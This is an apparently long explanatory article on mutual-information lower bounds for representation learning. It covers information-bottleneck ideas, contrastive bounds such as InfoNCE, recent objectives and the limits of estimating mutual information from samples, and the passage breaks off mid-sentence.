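# Mutual-information lower bounds for representation learning and the risk of over-compression

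## What does it mean for a representation to keep what a task needs?

In representation learning, a program learns an encoder, which maps a raw input X (an image, a recording, the state of a robot) to a shorter output Z, the representation. Other programs then work from Z alone. One family of methods trains the encoder using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information usually can't be computed exactly for images and sound, so these methods train the encoder to increase a lower bound that can be computed. An encoder that shortens its input discards some of the information in it, and it has over-compressed if a later prediction or decision needs that information.

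Image search is an everyday example. Encoder pairs such as CLIP and SigLIP 2 turn a picture and a caption into two vectors, and a search engine ranks pictures by the inner product of the two. The vectors work well for finding a dog and a sofa, but badly for finding a dog to the left of a sofa. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) tested ten encoders of this type on an index of 118,287 photographs. They compared each correct picture with others that showed the same two kinds of object in reversed positions. The correct picture scored higher in 51 to 53% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Larger models and more data have not solved this problem.

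### Counting what is kept

As a toy example, suppose an observation X consists of three independent fair bits: the object (dog or cat), its position (left or right) and the lighting (day or night).

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Each of the three bits has an entropy of 1 bit, and X as a whole has 3. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after seeing Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that Z removes:

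I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

It is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Conditional mutual information measures what X can still add about Y for someone who already has Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

Suppose Z holds only the object bit and Y is the position. Then Z removes none of the uncertainty about Y, while X would remove all of it, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit.

The data-processing inequality states that computing on data cannot add information. If Z depends on Y only through X, as the output of an encoder does, then

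I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

We can write the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y in two ways: I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The second term on the left is zero because Z adds no information about Y once X is known. The shortfall is therefore I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z), which is the information about Y that X could still add once Z is known.

Mutual information measures what a representation contributes to some tasks exactly, and to others only roughly. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) evaluates a representation Z by how much it lowers a decision-maker's best achievable average loss. If the decision-maker must give a probability for each outcome and incurs a loss of −log p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurs, the reduction is I(Z;Y) itself. If the decision-maker must name a single outcome and only errors count, the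 reduction can be zero even when I(Z;Y) is positive. Suppose an event has probability 0.9, and a signal is equally likely to move that probability to 0.8 or to 1. The signal carries about 0.11 bit about the event, but the best guess is "yes" in either case, so the error rate stays at 10%. Discarding information about a target cannot improve the best possible decision, but discarding a given number of bits may raise the best achievable average loss a great deal or not at all, depending on the task.

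### Sufficient, and no more than sufficient

A representation is sufficient for a target Y if it keeps everything the input has to tell about Y, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), or equivalently I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Copying the input always passes this test. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, therefore set beside it the notion of a minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps all the information about Y and as little as possible about X. They also split the content of a representation in two:

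I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The first term is predictive of the target and the second is superfluous to it. For the toy observation, with naming the object as the task, the figures in bits are these:

| Z holds | I(X;Z) | About the object | About the position | For naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object, position, lighting | 3 | 1 | 1 | sufficient |
| object, lighting | 2 | 1 | 0 | sufficient |
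| object | 1 | 1 | 0 | minimal sufficient |
| position | 1 | 0 | 1 | not sufficient |

The third row is the ideal representation for naming the object, but it has lost the whole bit needed to locate it, so no classifier using it can tell left from right more than half the time. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) produced something close to this with real encoders and short videos of a handwritten digit drifting across a photograph. They chose training pairs that steered one encoder towards the digit's identity and another towards its position. The first encoder had a 16.8% error rate in naming the digit and an error of 13.6 pixels in locating it, compared with 57.9% and 3.95 pixels for the second.

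Exact minimal sufficiency is rarely practical. In real data almost every input implies slightly different odds for Y, and then an encoder can merge hardly any two inputs without some loss. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced the strict requirement with a trade-off. Written with the compression weight β on the information kept about the input, the encoder maximises

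I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

A larger β buys a shorter code at the price of relevant information. (In the original paper β multiplies the other term, so it is the reciprocal of the one here.)

Their starting point was a complaint about the older theory of lossy compression, rate distortion theory, which needs a distortion function: a rule, fixed in advance, for how bad each error of reconstruction is. For speech nobody knows the right rule, and an arbitrary one amounts to an arbitrary choice of features. A second variable removes the need to choose. With Y given, the optimal encoder assigns an input x to a code z with probability

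p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Two inputs share a code to the extent that they support the same predictions about Y, however different they look. With the object as Y, a dog on the left by day and a dog on the right by night belong together. With position as Y, they belong apart.

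Discarding the superfluous part of an observation reduces the number of labelled examples a learner needs and can make it more robust. A learner that simply memorises labels has to see all eight versions of the toy observation, but if it receives only the object bit, discarding the other two bits, it has to see only two values, a quarter as many. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun cite a result of the same form for learning in general, in which compressing by M bits has the same effect as multiplying the number of training examples by 2^M. If the labelled photographs happen to show dogs by day and cats by night, a classifier with access to the lighting may come to rely on it and then fail on a dog at night. A classifier that receives only the object bit cannot rely on the lighting.

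Evidence is mixed on whether trained networks need such compression. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun cite two studies from 2019. In one, accuracy on new data rose with the compression of the last layer. In the other, by Saxe and colleagues, deep linear networks generalised without compressing. The case for minimality is better read as an argument about what a short representation can save than as a general rule about how networks learn.

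Both benefits also depend on the discarded part being superfluous, which can only be judged once Y is specified. Tishby and colleagues gave the example of a speech recording, where the relevant variable is the transcript for recognising words and the speaker's identity for recognising people. Designers of speech systems still face this choice. In *Phonological Tokenizer*, Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026) describe two current ways of turning speech into discrete tokens, one that mainly captures the words and one that keeps the acoustic detail, and judge neither ideal for tasks that depend on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

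In images, too, the same variation can be a nuisance, something the task does not need, for one purpose and the signal for another. Colour plays a minor part in recognising the everyday objects of the CIFAR-100 image set, but in *Planckian Jitter* (2022) a training scheme that left hue and saturation undistorted raised accuracy on 102 kinds of flower by 5.49 percentage points, to 41.96%. Mirroring an image seldom changes what object it shows, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign (*Position*, 2026).

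Sufficiency carries over from finer tasks to coarser ones, but not the other way. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that two representations with the same information about a task also have the same information about any coarser task computed from it. If one of the two is the input itself, it follows that a representation sufficient for the first task is sufficient for the coarser one. For example, a representation that suffices to name a dog's breed also suffices to tell dogs from cats. The finest task is to reconstruct the input X, so a representation is sufficient for every task computed from X only if it loses no information about X, and any compression relies on a guess about which tasks will come up.

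### Present and easy to use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the trouble with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, and they are of no use to anyone who cannot break it. Their remedy is to fix a family V of predictors and measure only what that family can extract:

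I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

Here H_V is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in V achieves, without Z in the first term and with Z in the second. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference equals ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information, although it creates none in Shannon's sense.

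A representation of the toy observation can also contain the object's identity in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Let Z consist of the lighting bit and a second bit that is 1 when object and lighting differ. Together they determine the object, so I(Z;Y) = 1 bit and Z is sufficient for naming it. But each bit alone is independent of the object. A logistic classifier can only add up weighted evidence from each bit, so even the best one does no better than assigning a probability of one half every time, and the information usable by a linear classifier is zero. A small nonlinear network would recover the full bit. The standard test of a representation is linear evaluation, which freezes the encoder and measures how well a linear classifier predicts labels from its output. A poor score may therefore mean that the information is missing, or only that a linear classifier cannot use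 it.

The image encoders that confuse left and right have both defects. On clean photographs of two objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou compared the vector of each picture with that of its mirror image. A linear classifier trained on the difference identified which object was on the left with 77 to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder, so the vectors contained the information. Yet nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance even after a search through a million captions, because the direction in which captions differ is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the pictures differ.

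On artificial scenes with two cut-out objects on a plain background, by contrast, classifiers could tell almost perfectly from the vectors whether the objects lay side by side or one above the other, but not which object was on which side. For nine encoders, both linear and nonlinear classifiers stayed near chance on that second question. The same nonlinear classifiers did recover an artificial signal that the experimenters had planted at the same strength, which is evidence, though not proof, that the missing information was absent from the vectors. The full four-way arrangement could still be decoded with 81 to 99% accuracy from the grid of local features that each encoder pools into its single vector. The loss therefore happened in the final pooling step, and by the data-processing inequality, no later processing of the pooled vector alone can undo it.

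The two defects need different repairs: a better reader in one case and more information in the other. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Readout Blindness*, show how much of a failure can come from the reader. A score that treats a caption as an unordered bag of words must rate "dog left of sofa" and "sofa left of dog" equally, whatever the encoder has learned. On one set of left–right questions, CLIP's own score, which responds to word order, was right 49.64% of the time with the correct picture and 49.69% with an unrelated one. Li, Du and colleagues recovered the direction without further training by matching words to image regions in the same frozen features and comparing the regions' positions.

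Researchers also make the opposite error of assuming that information is absent when it is only inconvenient. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) reports that researchers often assumed that converting speech to discrete tokens removes the speaker's identity, until a direct test found it still present and accessible.

All of these definitions require Y, which the designer of an encoder usually lacks. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that people now expect trained systems to transfer to tasks that nobody had specified at training time. Designers commonly replace the missing target with another observation, such as a second crop of the same photograph or a later moment of the same recording, and train the encoder to keep what its input reveals about that observation. The encoder can then be sufficient, even minimal sufficient,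 for the substitute, but whether it is sufficient for the eventual task depends on what the substitute and the task have in common. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the underlying method, maximising the information between a representation and a chosen signal, to the Infomax principle of the field's earliest years. The textbook's first warning about this method is that mutual information is computationally hard even to estimate for the data that matter.

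## How does a lower bound on mutual information become a training loss?

Mutual information is an average, and averages are usually easy to estimate from examples. For two paired variables X and Y, such as two crops of one photograph, the quantity to average is the logarithm of a ratio:

I(X;Y) = E_pair[ log( p(x|y) / p(x) ) ].

Here E_pair is the average over true pairs, drawn from p(x,y). The ratio is above 1 when seeing y makes x more likely. A data set provides many pairs but not the ratio, because nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph, either on its own or given another crop of it.

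If the variables take only a few values, counting can replace the formula, but counting fails for pictures. Suppose a data set has a million pairs and no picture occurs twice. Counting gives each picture and each observed pair a probability of one in a million, so every ratio is a million and the estimate is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. Shuffling the partners, which destroys all the information, would leave the estimate unchanged. A usable estimate needs some assumption about which pictures resemble each other, and a neural network can supply one.

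The network supplies the trainable function in a lower bound, an expression that never exceeds I(X;Y) for any choice of function and comes close to it for a good one. Raising this expression raises the minimum amount of information guaranteed by the data. Raising an upper bound would guarantee nothing, so upper bounds are used as penalties on information instead. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives the main lower bounds from one another. The derivations use natural logarithms, which give values in nats, and the worked examples use base 2.

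### Guessing one variable from the other

The starting point is a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. It uses a decoder, a model q(x|y) that takes y and assigns a probability to every possible x. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by q(x|y) splits the information exactly in two:

I(X;Y) = E_pair[ log( q(x|y) / p(x) ) ] + E_y[ D( p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y) ) ].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true conditional distribution and the decoder, averaged over y. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

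I(X;Y) ≥ E_pair[ log q(x|y) ] + H(X).

The lower bound E[log q(x|y)] + H(X) equals I(X;Y) when the decoder q(x|y) matches p(x|y). Otherwise, it is too low by the average KL divergence of p(x|y) from q(x|y). For example, suppose X is one of 8 equally likely sources and y reveals which one, so H(X) and I(X;Y) are both 3 bits. If the decoder always gives the right source probability ½, the bound is −1 + 3 = 2 bits.

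H(X) is unknown for photographs, so we can't calculate the bound's value. We can still use its gradient, because H(X) depends on neither the decoder nor the encoder that produced y. Improving the first term therefore improves the bound by the same amount.

The drawback is that the decoder must assign probabilities to whole images. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) considered this wasteful in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. An image may contain thousands of bits, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories contains 10, and a model that must account for every pixel uses most of its capacity on detail.

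### From a decoder to a critic

A critic f(x,y) is a lighter tool. It returns one number, a score for how likely x and y are to belong together. To turn it into a decoder, take the data distribution and reweight it:

q(x|y) = p(x) e^f(x,y) / Z(y), with Z(y) = E_x[ e^f(x,y) ].

Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. When this decoder goes into the Barber–Agakov bound, the unknown p(x) cancels:

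I(X;Y) ≥ E_pair[ f(x,y) ] − E_y[ log Z(y) ].

The model no longer has to generate x. The optimal critic is log( p(x|y) / p(x) ) + c(y), where c can be any function of y because adding c(y) changes both terms of the bound equally and leaves the bound the same.

The remaining obstacle is log Z(y), the logarithm of an average over every possible x, needed separately for each y. There are two standard ways round it. One uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. It gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

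I(X;Y) ≥ E_pair[ f(x,y) ] − log E_mix[ e^f(x,y) ].

E_mix is the average over x and y drawn separately, which in practice means shuffling which y is paired with each x in a data set. The optimal critic is now the log ratio plus a single constant.

The other way uses a straight line that touches the logarithm curve from above. For any a > 0,

log z ≤ z/a + log a − 1,

with equality at z = a. Choosing a = e reduces the right-hand side to z/e and gives the bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

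I(X;Y) ≥ E_pair[ f(x,y) ] − (1/e) E_mix[ e^f(x,y) ].

The optimal critic for the Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan (NWJ) bound is 1 + log( p(x|y) / p(x) ). The formula has no free constant, so the critic has to learn the correct scale as well as the ranking.

Both bounds increase when a critic scores true pairs higher and shuffled pairs lower. They can also train encoders g and h if the critic receives only g(x) and h(y) as inputs. Each is then a lower bound on I(g(X);h(Y)), which cannot exceed I(X;Y) by the data-processing inequality. If the encoders discard what the two observations have in common, the critic cannot distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, and the gradient passes through the critic to correct the encoders.

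### Estimating the bound from a mini-batch

*MINE* (mutual information neural estimation, 2018) made the Donsker–Varadhan bound practical by training a neural network as the critic with gradient ascent. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes MINE's estimate as a provable lower bound in the limit of large samples.

A training step, however, uses only a mini-batch of perhaps 64 pairs, and replaces log E_mix[e^f] with the logarithm of a batch average. By Jensen's inequality, this logarithm is too low on average, so subtracting it gives an estimate that is, on average, above the Donsker–Varadhan value for the same critic. That value lies below the mutual information, so the estimate can fall on either side of the mutual information. Poole and colleagues conclude that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

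The error can be large. Suppose both views reveal the source in the eight-source problem, and the critic scores 3 when the sources match and −10 when they differ. Using 2^f in place of e^f to get a result in bits, the exact Donsker–Varadhan value is 2.999 bits, just under the true mutual information of 3 bits. If the second term is estimated from four shuffled pairs, however, 59% of batches contain no matches. In those batches the average of 2^f is 2⁻¹⁰, and the estimate is 3 + 10 = 13 bits. The mean estimate over all batches is about 8.4 bits, and lowering the score for mismatches would increase it without limit.

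The straight-line inequality provides a repair. It holds for any positive a, including a running average of e^f over earlier batches. *MINE* had proposed a correction of this kind as a heuristic for its biased gradients, and Poole and colleagues showed that the corrected gradients are exactly those of the bound

I(X;Y) ≥ E_pair[ f(x,y) ] − E_mix[ e^f(x,y) ]/a − log a + 1.

Evaluating this expression, instead of the Donsker–Varadhan one, gives an estimate that is a valid lower bound on average.

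Training an encoder doesn't require a value in nats. For this reason, Deep InfoMax, an image method introduced in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), can use other measures of dependence. One version trains the critic to classify pairs as true or shuffled, which corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was insensitive to the number of shuffled examples and outperformed the contrastive bound InfoNCE when there were few of them.

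### Picking the true partner out of K

InfoNCE replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. The critic receives one y and K candidates for x, and must pick out the one that is y's true partner. Van den Oord and colleagues introduced the loss and argued that it gives a lower bound on mutual information, but their argument relied on an approximation. Poole and colleagues later gave the first proof, starting from the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound.

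Take a true pair (x₁, y) and draw K − 1 further values x₂, …, x_K independently. The extra draws have no bearing on y, so the whole collection has the same mutual information with y as x₁ alone. Apply the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound to the collection, with the critic

1 + log( e^f(x₁,y) / m ), where m = (1/K) Σⱼ e^f(xⱼ,y).

The quantity m estimates Z(y) from the K candidates, including the true partner. Substitution gives

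I(X;Y) ≥ 1 + E[ log( e^f(x₁,y) / m ) ] − E_mix[ e^f(x₁,y) / m ].

In the last term y is independent of all K candidates, so x₁ has no special position and the expected ratio is the same for each of them. The K ratios always add up to K, because m is their average numerator, so each has an expected value of 1. The last term therefore cancels the leading 1, and the bound becomes

I(X;Y) ≥ E[ log( e^f(x₁,y) / m ) ] = log K − L,

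L = −E[ log( e^f(x₁,y) / Σⱼ e^f(xⱼ,y) ) ].

The fraction inside L is the probability that a softmax classifier assigns to the true partner, and L is that classifier's cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification with K classes. Minimising L therefore maximises a lower bound on mutual information.

The optimal critic is again the log ratio plus any function c(y), which now cancels between the numerator and the denominator. If the encoder is random and its density p(y|x) is known, log p(y|x) is an optimal critic, and only the encoder needs training. Because the denominator includes the true partner, the fraction cannot exceed 1. L therefore cannot be negative, and the bound cannot exceed log K however much information the pair shares, which prevents the runaway estimates of the previous example.

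Van den Oord and colleagues devised this loss for contrastive predictive coding, where the pair is the past and future of one signal. For speech, a convolutional network produces one vector z for every 10 milliseconds of the waveform, and a recurrent network summarises the vectors so far in a context vector c. The critic scores a candidate z for the vector k steps ahead as z·W_k c, with a separate matrix W_k for each k from 1 to 12. The negatives come from elsewhere in the batch.

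The researchers trained the encoder on 100 hours of read English without labels. A linear classifier using the encoder's representation was 64.6% accurate at identifying which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken, compared with 39.7% using standard hand-designed audio features and 74.6% for a network of the same architecture trained on the labels. A classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, so part of the shortfall came from information that was present in the representation but that a linear classifier could not extract. Using the same representation, a linear classifier was 97.4% accurate at identifying which of 251 people was speaking, close to the supervised network's 98.5%.

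### One training step

With two encoders g and h, which may share all their weights, a step of InfoNCE training runs as follows:

1. Draw K positive pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K), each from its own randomly chosen source.
2. Encode every observation, giving g(x₁), …, g(x_K) and h(y₁), …, h(y_K).
3. Score all K × K combinations. A common score is the cosine of the angle between h(yᵢ) and g(xⱼ), divided by a temperature τ such as 0.1, so that small differences in angle count for more.
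4. For each yᵢ, apply a softmax to its K scores to get probabilities pᵢⱼ over the candidates, and compute L = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ.
5. Compute the gradient of L, and update the encoders and any parameters of the critic together.

Each pair supplies the positive for its own row and a negative for every other row, so K pairs yield K² comparisons with no extra sampling. The gradient of L with respect to the score of yᵢ and xⱼ is pᵢⱼ/K for a negative and (pᵢᵢ − 1)/K for the true partner. The update therefore lowers the scores most for wrong candidates to which the classifier currently assigns high probability, and has almost no effect on those with probability near zero. Swapping the roles of x and y gives an equally valid loss.

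The number of network passes needed per batch depends on the form of the critic. For a batch of K pairs, a critic that takes an inner product of separately computed vectors needs 2K passes, while a joint critic, which takes x and y together as one input, needs K². On artificial data, Poole and colleagues found that joint critics generally worked better for the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice. The encoder and critic are both trained to maximise the same bound, unlike the two networks in a generative adversarial network, where one minimises what the other maximises.

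### Eight sources, in bits

Suppose again that two views each reveal which of 8 equally likely sources they came from and share no other information, so I(X;Y) = 3 bits. The ratio p(x|y)/p(x) is 8 if the sources match and 0 if they don't. An optimal critic reproduces this ratio up to a constant factor, so the softmax divides its probability equally among the candidates from the same source as y.

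If n of the K − 1 negatives happen to come from the same source as the true partner, the partner gets probability 1/(1 + n), and the loss is log₂(1 + n) bits. Each negative matches with probability 1/8. For K = 4, the expected loss is this sum:

| Matching negatives, n | Probability | Loss, log₂(1 + n) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 343/512 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 147/512 | 1 | 0.287 |
| 2 | 21/512 | 1.585 | 0.065 |
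| 3 | 1/512 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.356 |

The bound is log₂ 4 − 0.356, or about 1.64 bits. The same calculation for other batch sizes gives:

| K | Ceiling, log₂ K | Expected loss | Certified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.37 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 6 | 3.08 | 2.92 |

Every row uses a perfect critic, so the shortfall comes entirely from the number of candidates. At K = 8 the ceiling, log K, equals the true mutual information, but the bound is still a quarter below it. The loss rises down the table even though the bound improves, so losses at different batch sizes can be compared only after subtracting each from its own log K.

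A second derivation explains the shortfall exactly. Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026), in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, shuffle the candidates and let U be the position of the true partner. They prove that

I(X;Y) = I(Y; candidates) + I(U; Y, candidates).

With an optimal critic, InfoNCE measures the last term, which is how much y and the candidates reveal about the partner's position. The other term on the right is how much the candidates reveal about y before anyone knows which of them is the partner. With four candidates, the source of y must be among at most four of the eight, which gives 1.36 bits on average. Identifying the partner gives the other 1.64 bits. A list of 64 candidates usually contains all eight sources in similar numbers, so it reveals only 0.08 bit about y.

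Real encoders also score close to the ceiling. Beitollahi and colleagues trained an encoder with a standard InfoNCE loss, and it scored 5.21 nats, or about 7.5 bits, on held-out batches of 256 photographs, for which the ceiling is 8 bits.

### What newer objectives change

Larger batches tighten the bound, but they need more memory, and much recent work tries to get by without them. Guo, Pires and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning via Non-Contrastive Mutual Information*, presented at the AISTATS conference in May, replaced comparisons within the batch with a running summary of the data. Their method is MINC, for mutual information non-contrastive. It starts from an existing objective, the spectral contrastive loss, which trains an encoder φ to maximise

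2 E_pair[ φ(x)·φ(y) ] − E_mix[ (φ(x)·φ(y))² ].

At the optimum, given enough dimensions, the inner product equals the ratio r = p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)), not its logarithm. The objective then equals 1 + E_mix[(r − 1)²]. The second term is the χ² information, which measures dependence on a different scale from mutual information. In the eight-source problem, an encoder reaches the optimum by assigning the sources eight perpendicular vectors of length √8. The χ² information is then 7, while the mutual information is 3 bits. Mutual information in nats cannot exceed log(1 + χ²), but this is only an upper bound, so a high score on this objective does not guarantee any number of bits.

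The advantage of the squared form is that the shuffled term can be rearranged:

E_mix[ (φ(x)·φ(y))² ] = E_y[ φ(y)ᵀ Λ φ(y) ], with Λ = E_x[ φ(x) φ(x)ᵀ ].

Λ is a square matrix with one row and one column per output dimension. MINC compares each vector with Λ instead of with every other vector. It keeps Λ as a moving average, which in the main experiments gives 80% weight to the old value and 20% to the new batch at each step. Giving the old value more weight includes more data in the average, but part of that data comes from an outdated encoder.

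MINC also sets the entries of Λ above the diagonal to zero, a device from the generalised Hebbian algorithm of 1989 that pushes the output dimensions towards independent directions. It computes Λ and one side of each pair with a target network, a slowly updated copy of the encoder. With both components removed, the encoder collapsed to an almost constant output, so the rewritten loss alone did not keep the contrastive loss's protection against collapse. Restoring the zeroed entries alone prevented the collapse, and adding the target network improved accuracy further.

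Guo and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the labels, and then tested them by linear evaluation. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Batch size | Spectral contrastive | MINC | Spectral contrastive, double width | MINC, double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.0 |
| 1,408 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
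| 4,096 | 70.1 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.7 |

MINC gained 0.9 to 1.2 points in all six comparisons, and with a batch of 512 it beat the older loss with a batch of 4,096. Each figure comes from a single training run, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be chance. MINC still trails BYOL, which trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself and uses no negatives. BYOL's published scores are 74.3% on the standard network and 77.4% on the wide one. SimCLR, a contrastive method of the InfoNCE type, scores lower than MINC on the standard network (69.3%) but higher on the wide one (74.2%). MINC worked best with the χ² measure, and did worse as Guo and colleagues moved the objective towards the Shannon measure.

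*Contrastive Mutual Information Learning* (Livne, 2025) presents cMIM, a method that adds a contrastive term to a generative model and doesn't need altered copies of an input as positive pairs. Livne reports that cMIM is much less sensitive to batch size than InfoNCE and outperforms it in classification and regression on images and molecules.

Beitollahi and colleagues apply InfoNCE twice. Encoding a batch of B inputs in D dimensions gives a table with B rows and D columns, and encoding a second view of the inputs gives another. Ordinary InfoNCE trains the encoder to match each row in the first table to the row for the same input in the second. The added loss trains it to match each column to the column for the same output dimension, using the column's values across the batch. An encoder whose dimensions all duplicate one another would fail at this second task. The added loss has D candidates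 for each match, here 8,192, regardless of the batch size.

The column version has a weaker guarantee because its columns all come from the same inputs and the same network, whereas the negatives in the row version are independent draws. The bound becomes log D − Δ − L, where Δ is a penalty for the dependence between columns and for any features that make one column recognisable without its partner. Nobody can compute Δ during training, so the method leaves it out and minimises the average of the two losses. Beitollahi and colleagues also prove that the row and column quantities both lie below the mutual information between the two whole tables. This is a loose upper limit, because if the 256 pairs in a batch are independent, the tables share 256 times as much information as a typical pair.

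The case for the combination is therefore mainly experimental. After 100 passes through ImageNet with a batch of 256, linear evaluation accuracy was 67.2% for the combined loss, 65.8% for columns alone and 64.2% for rows alone. The combined loss took 7% more training time than rows alone. The advantage of columns over rows was 3.4 points with a batch of 64 and 1.6 points with 256, the largest batch tested, so the results don't show how much would remain with batches in the thousands. When the whole network was then trained on the labels, the combined loss reached 73.2%, below both SimCLR (73.9%) and BYOL (74.5%).

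In one retrieval test, the image and text encoders were frozen and only a linear layer on each was trained. The combined loss ranked the right picture first for 10.5% of captions, compared with 7.8% for the loss over rows alone.

InfoNCE's optimal critic contains a free function c(y), so its scores give the density ratio only up to an unknown factor, and averaging them doesn't directly estimate mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fourth modification, which changes what the critic learns by adding a "none of the candidates is the partner" option to the multiple-choice question.

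In the eight-source problem, suppose there are four candidates, exactly one matches, and all five answers were equally likely beforehand. The correct probability for "none" is 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9. A critic that output a ratio of 16 instead of 8 would give the same probabilities under ordinary InfoNCE. With "none" as an extra answer, it would put "none" at 1/17 and have a higher average loss, so training fixes the scale of the ratio.

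The modified loss tracked the true mutual information more closely than any of the existing estimators on test problems with true values from 2 to 10 bits, using a batch size of 64. Ryu and colleagues then used it to train an image encoder on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under linear evaluation was 65.74%, compared with 65.98% for ordinary InfoNCE.

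## Does a higher bound mean a better representation?

Ryu and colleagues added a "none of the candidates" answer to InfoNCE, which made its estimate of mutual information much more accurate but did not improve the encoder it trained. A bound can be used to estimate how much information two variables share, or as a training loss, where it only has to push an encoder towards features that later tasks can use. Lower bounds give poor estimates when the mutual information is large, and in several experiments a higher or tighter bound came with equal or worse features.

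### What a finite sample can guarantee

The Donsker–Varadhan bound subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, and a few rare pairs with high scores can dominate that average. Suppose that in a sample of N pairs the critic scores F on every true pair and 0 on every shuffled one, so the estimate is F. Shuffled pairs that score F may still occur with probability 1/N. For large N, a sample of N shuffled pairs contains no such pair about 37% of the time. These pairs would add e^F/N to the true average, which lowers the true bound by about F − ln N. An estimate that allows for this possibility therefore cannot exceed ln N nats, however large F is.

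McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, extended this argument to every possible method. Take any procedure that computes a number B from N independent samples, and suppose that B ≤ I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99 whatever the distribution. Then for every distribution and any N of at least 50, with probability at least 0.96,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

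For a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Doubling the sample adds only 1.4 nats, and guaranteeing 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof compares the original distribution with a substitute that has much less information but produces samples of the same kind. Suppose Y is a copy of X, so that I(X;Y) = H(X), and X has so many equally likely values that a million draws almost certainly contain no repeat. The substitute uses only 10¹⁴ of those values, chosen at random. A million draws from the substitute contain no repeat 99.5% of the time, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the original. The substitute has ln 10¹⁴ = 32.2 nats of information, so B must be at most 32.2 on at least 99% of samples from the substitute. B must therefore also be at most 32.2 on nearly all samples from the original, even if the original has thousands of nats. For distributions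 with unequal probabilities, McAllester and Stratos keep the common values and spread the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones.

This limit applies to the whole data set and to any method, whereas the log K ceiling applies to one loss and one batch. The limit contradicts a theorem in *MINE* that a moderate number of samples is enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the contradiction to a misapplied inequality in *MINE*'s proof.

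The theorem rules out only guaranteed estimates that assume nothing about the distribution, so an estimate without that guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information, but it can be large without an enormous sample.

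### Noise that grows with the information

A perfect critic doesn't remove the difficulty. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, calculated how much the estimates vary from sample to sample. Let r be the true ratio p(x|y)/p(x). Its average over shuffled pairs is exactly 1, and both the Donsker–Varadhan and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimates need a sample average of it. The variance of r is

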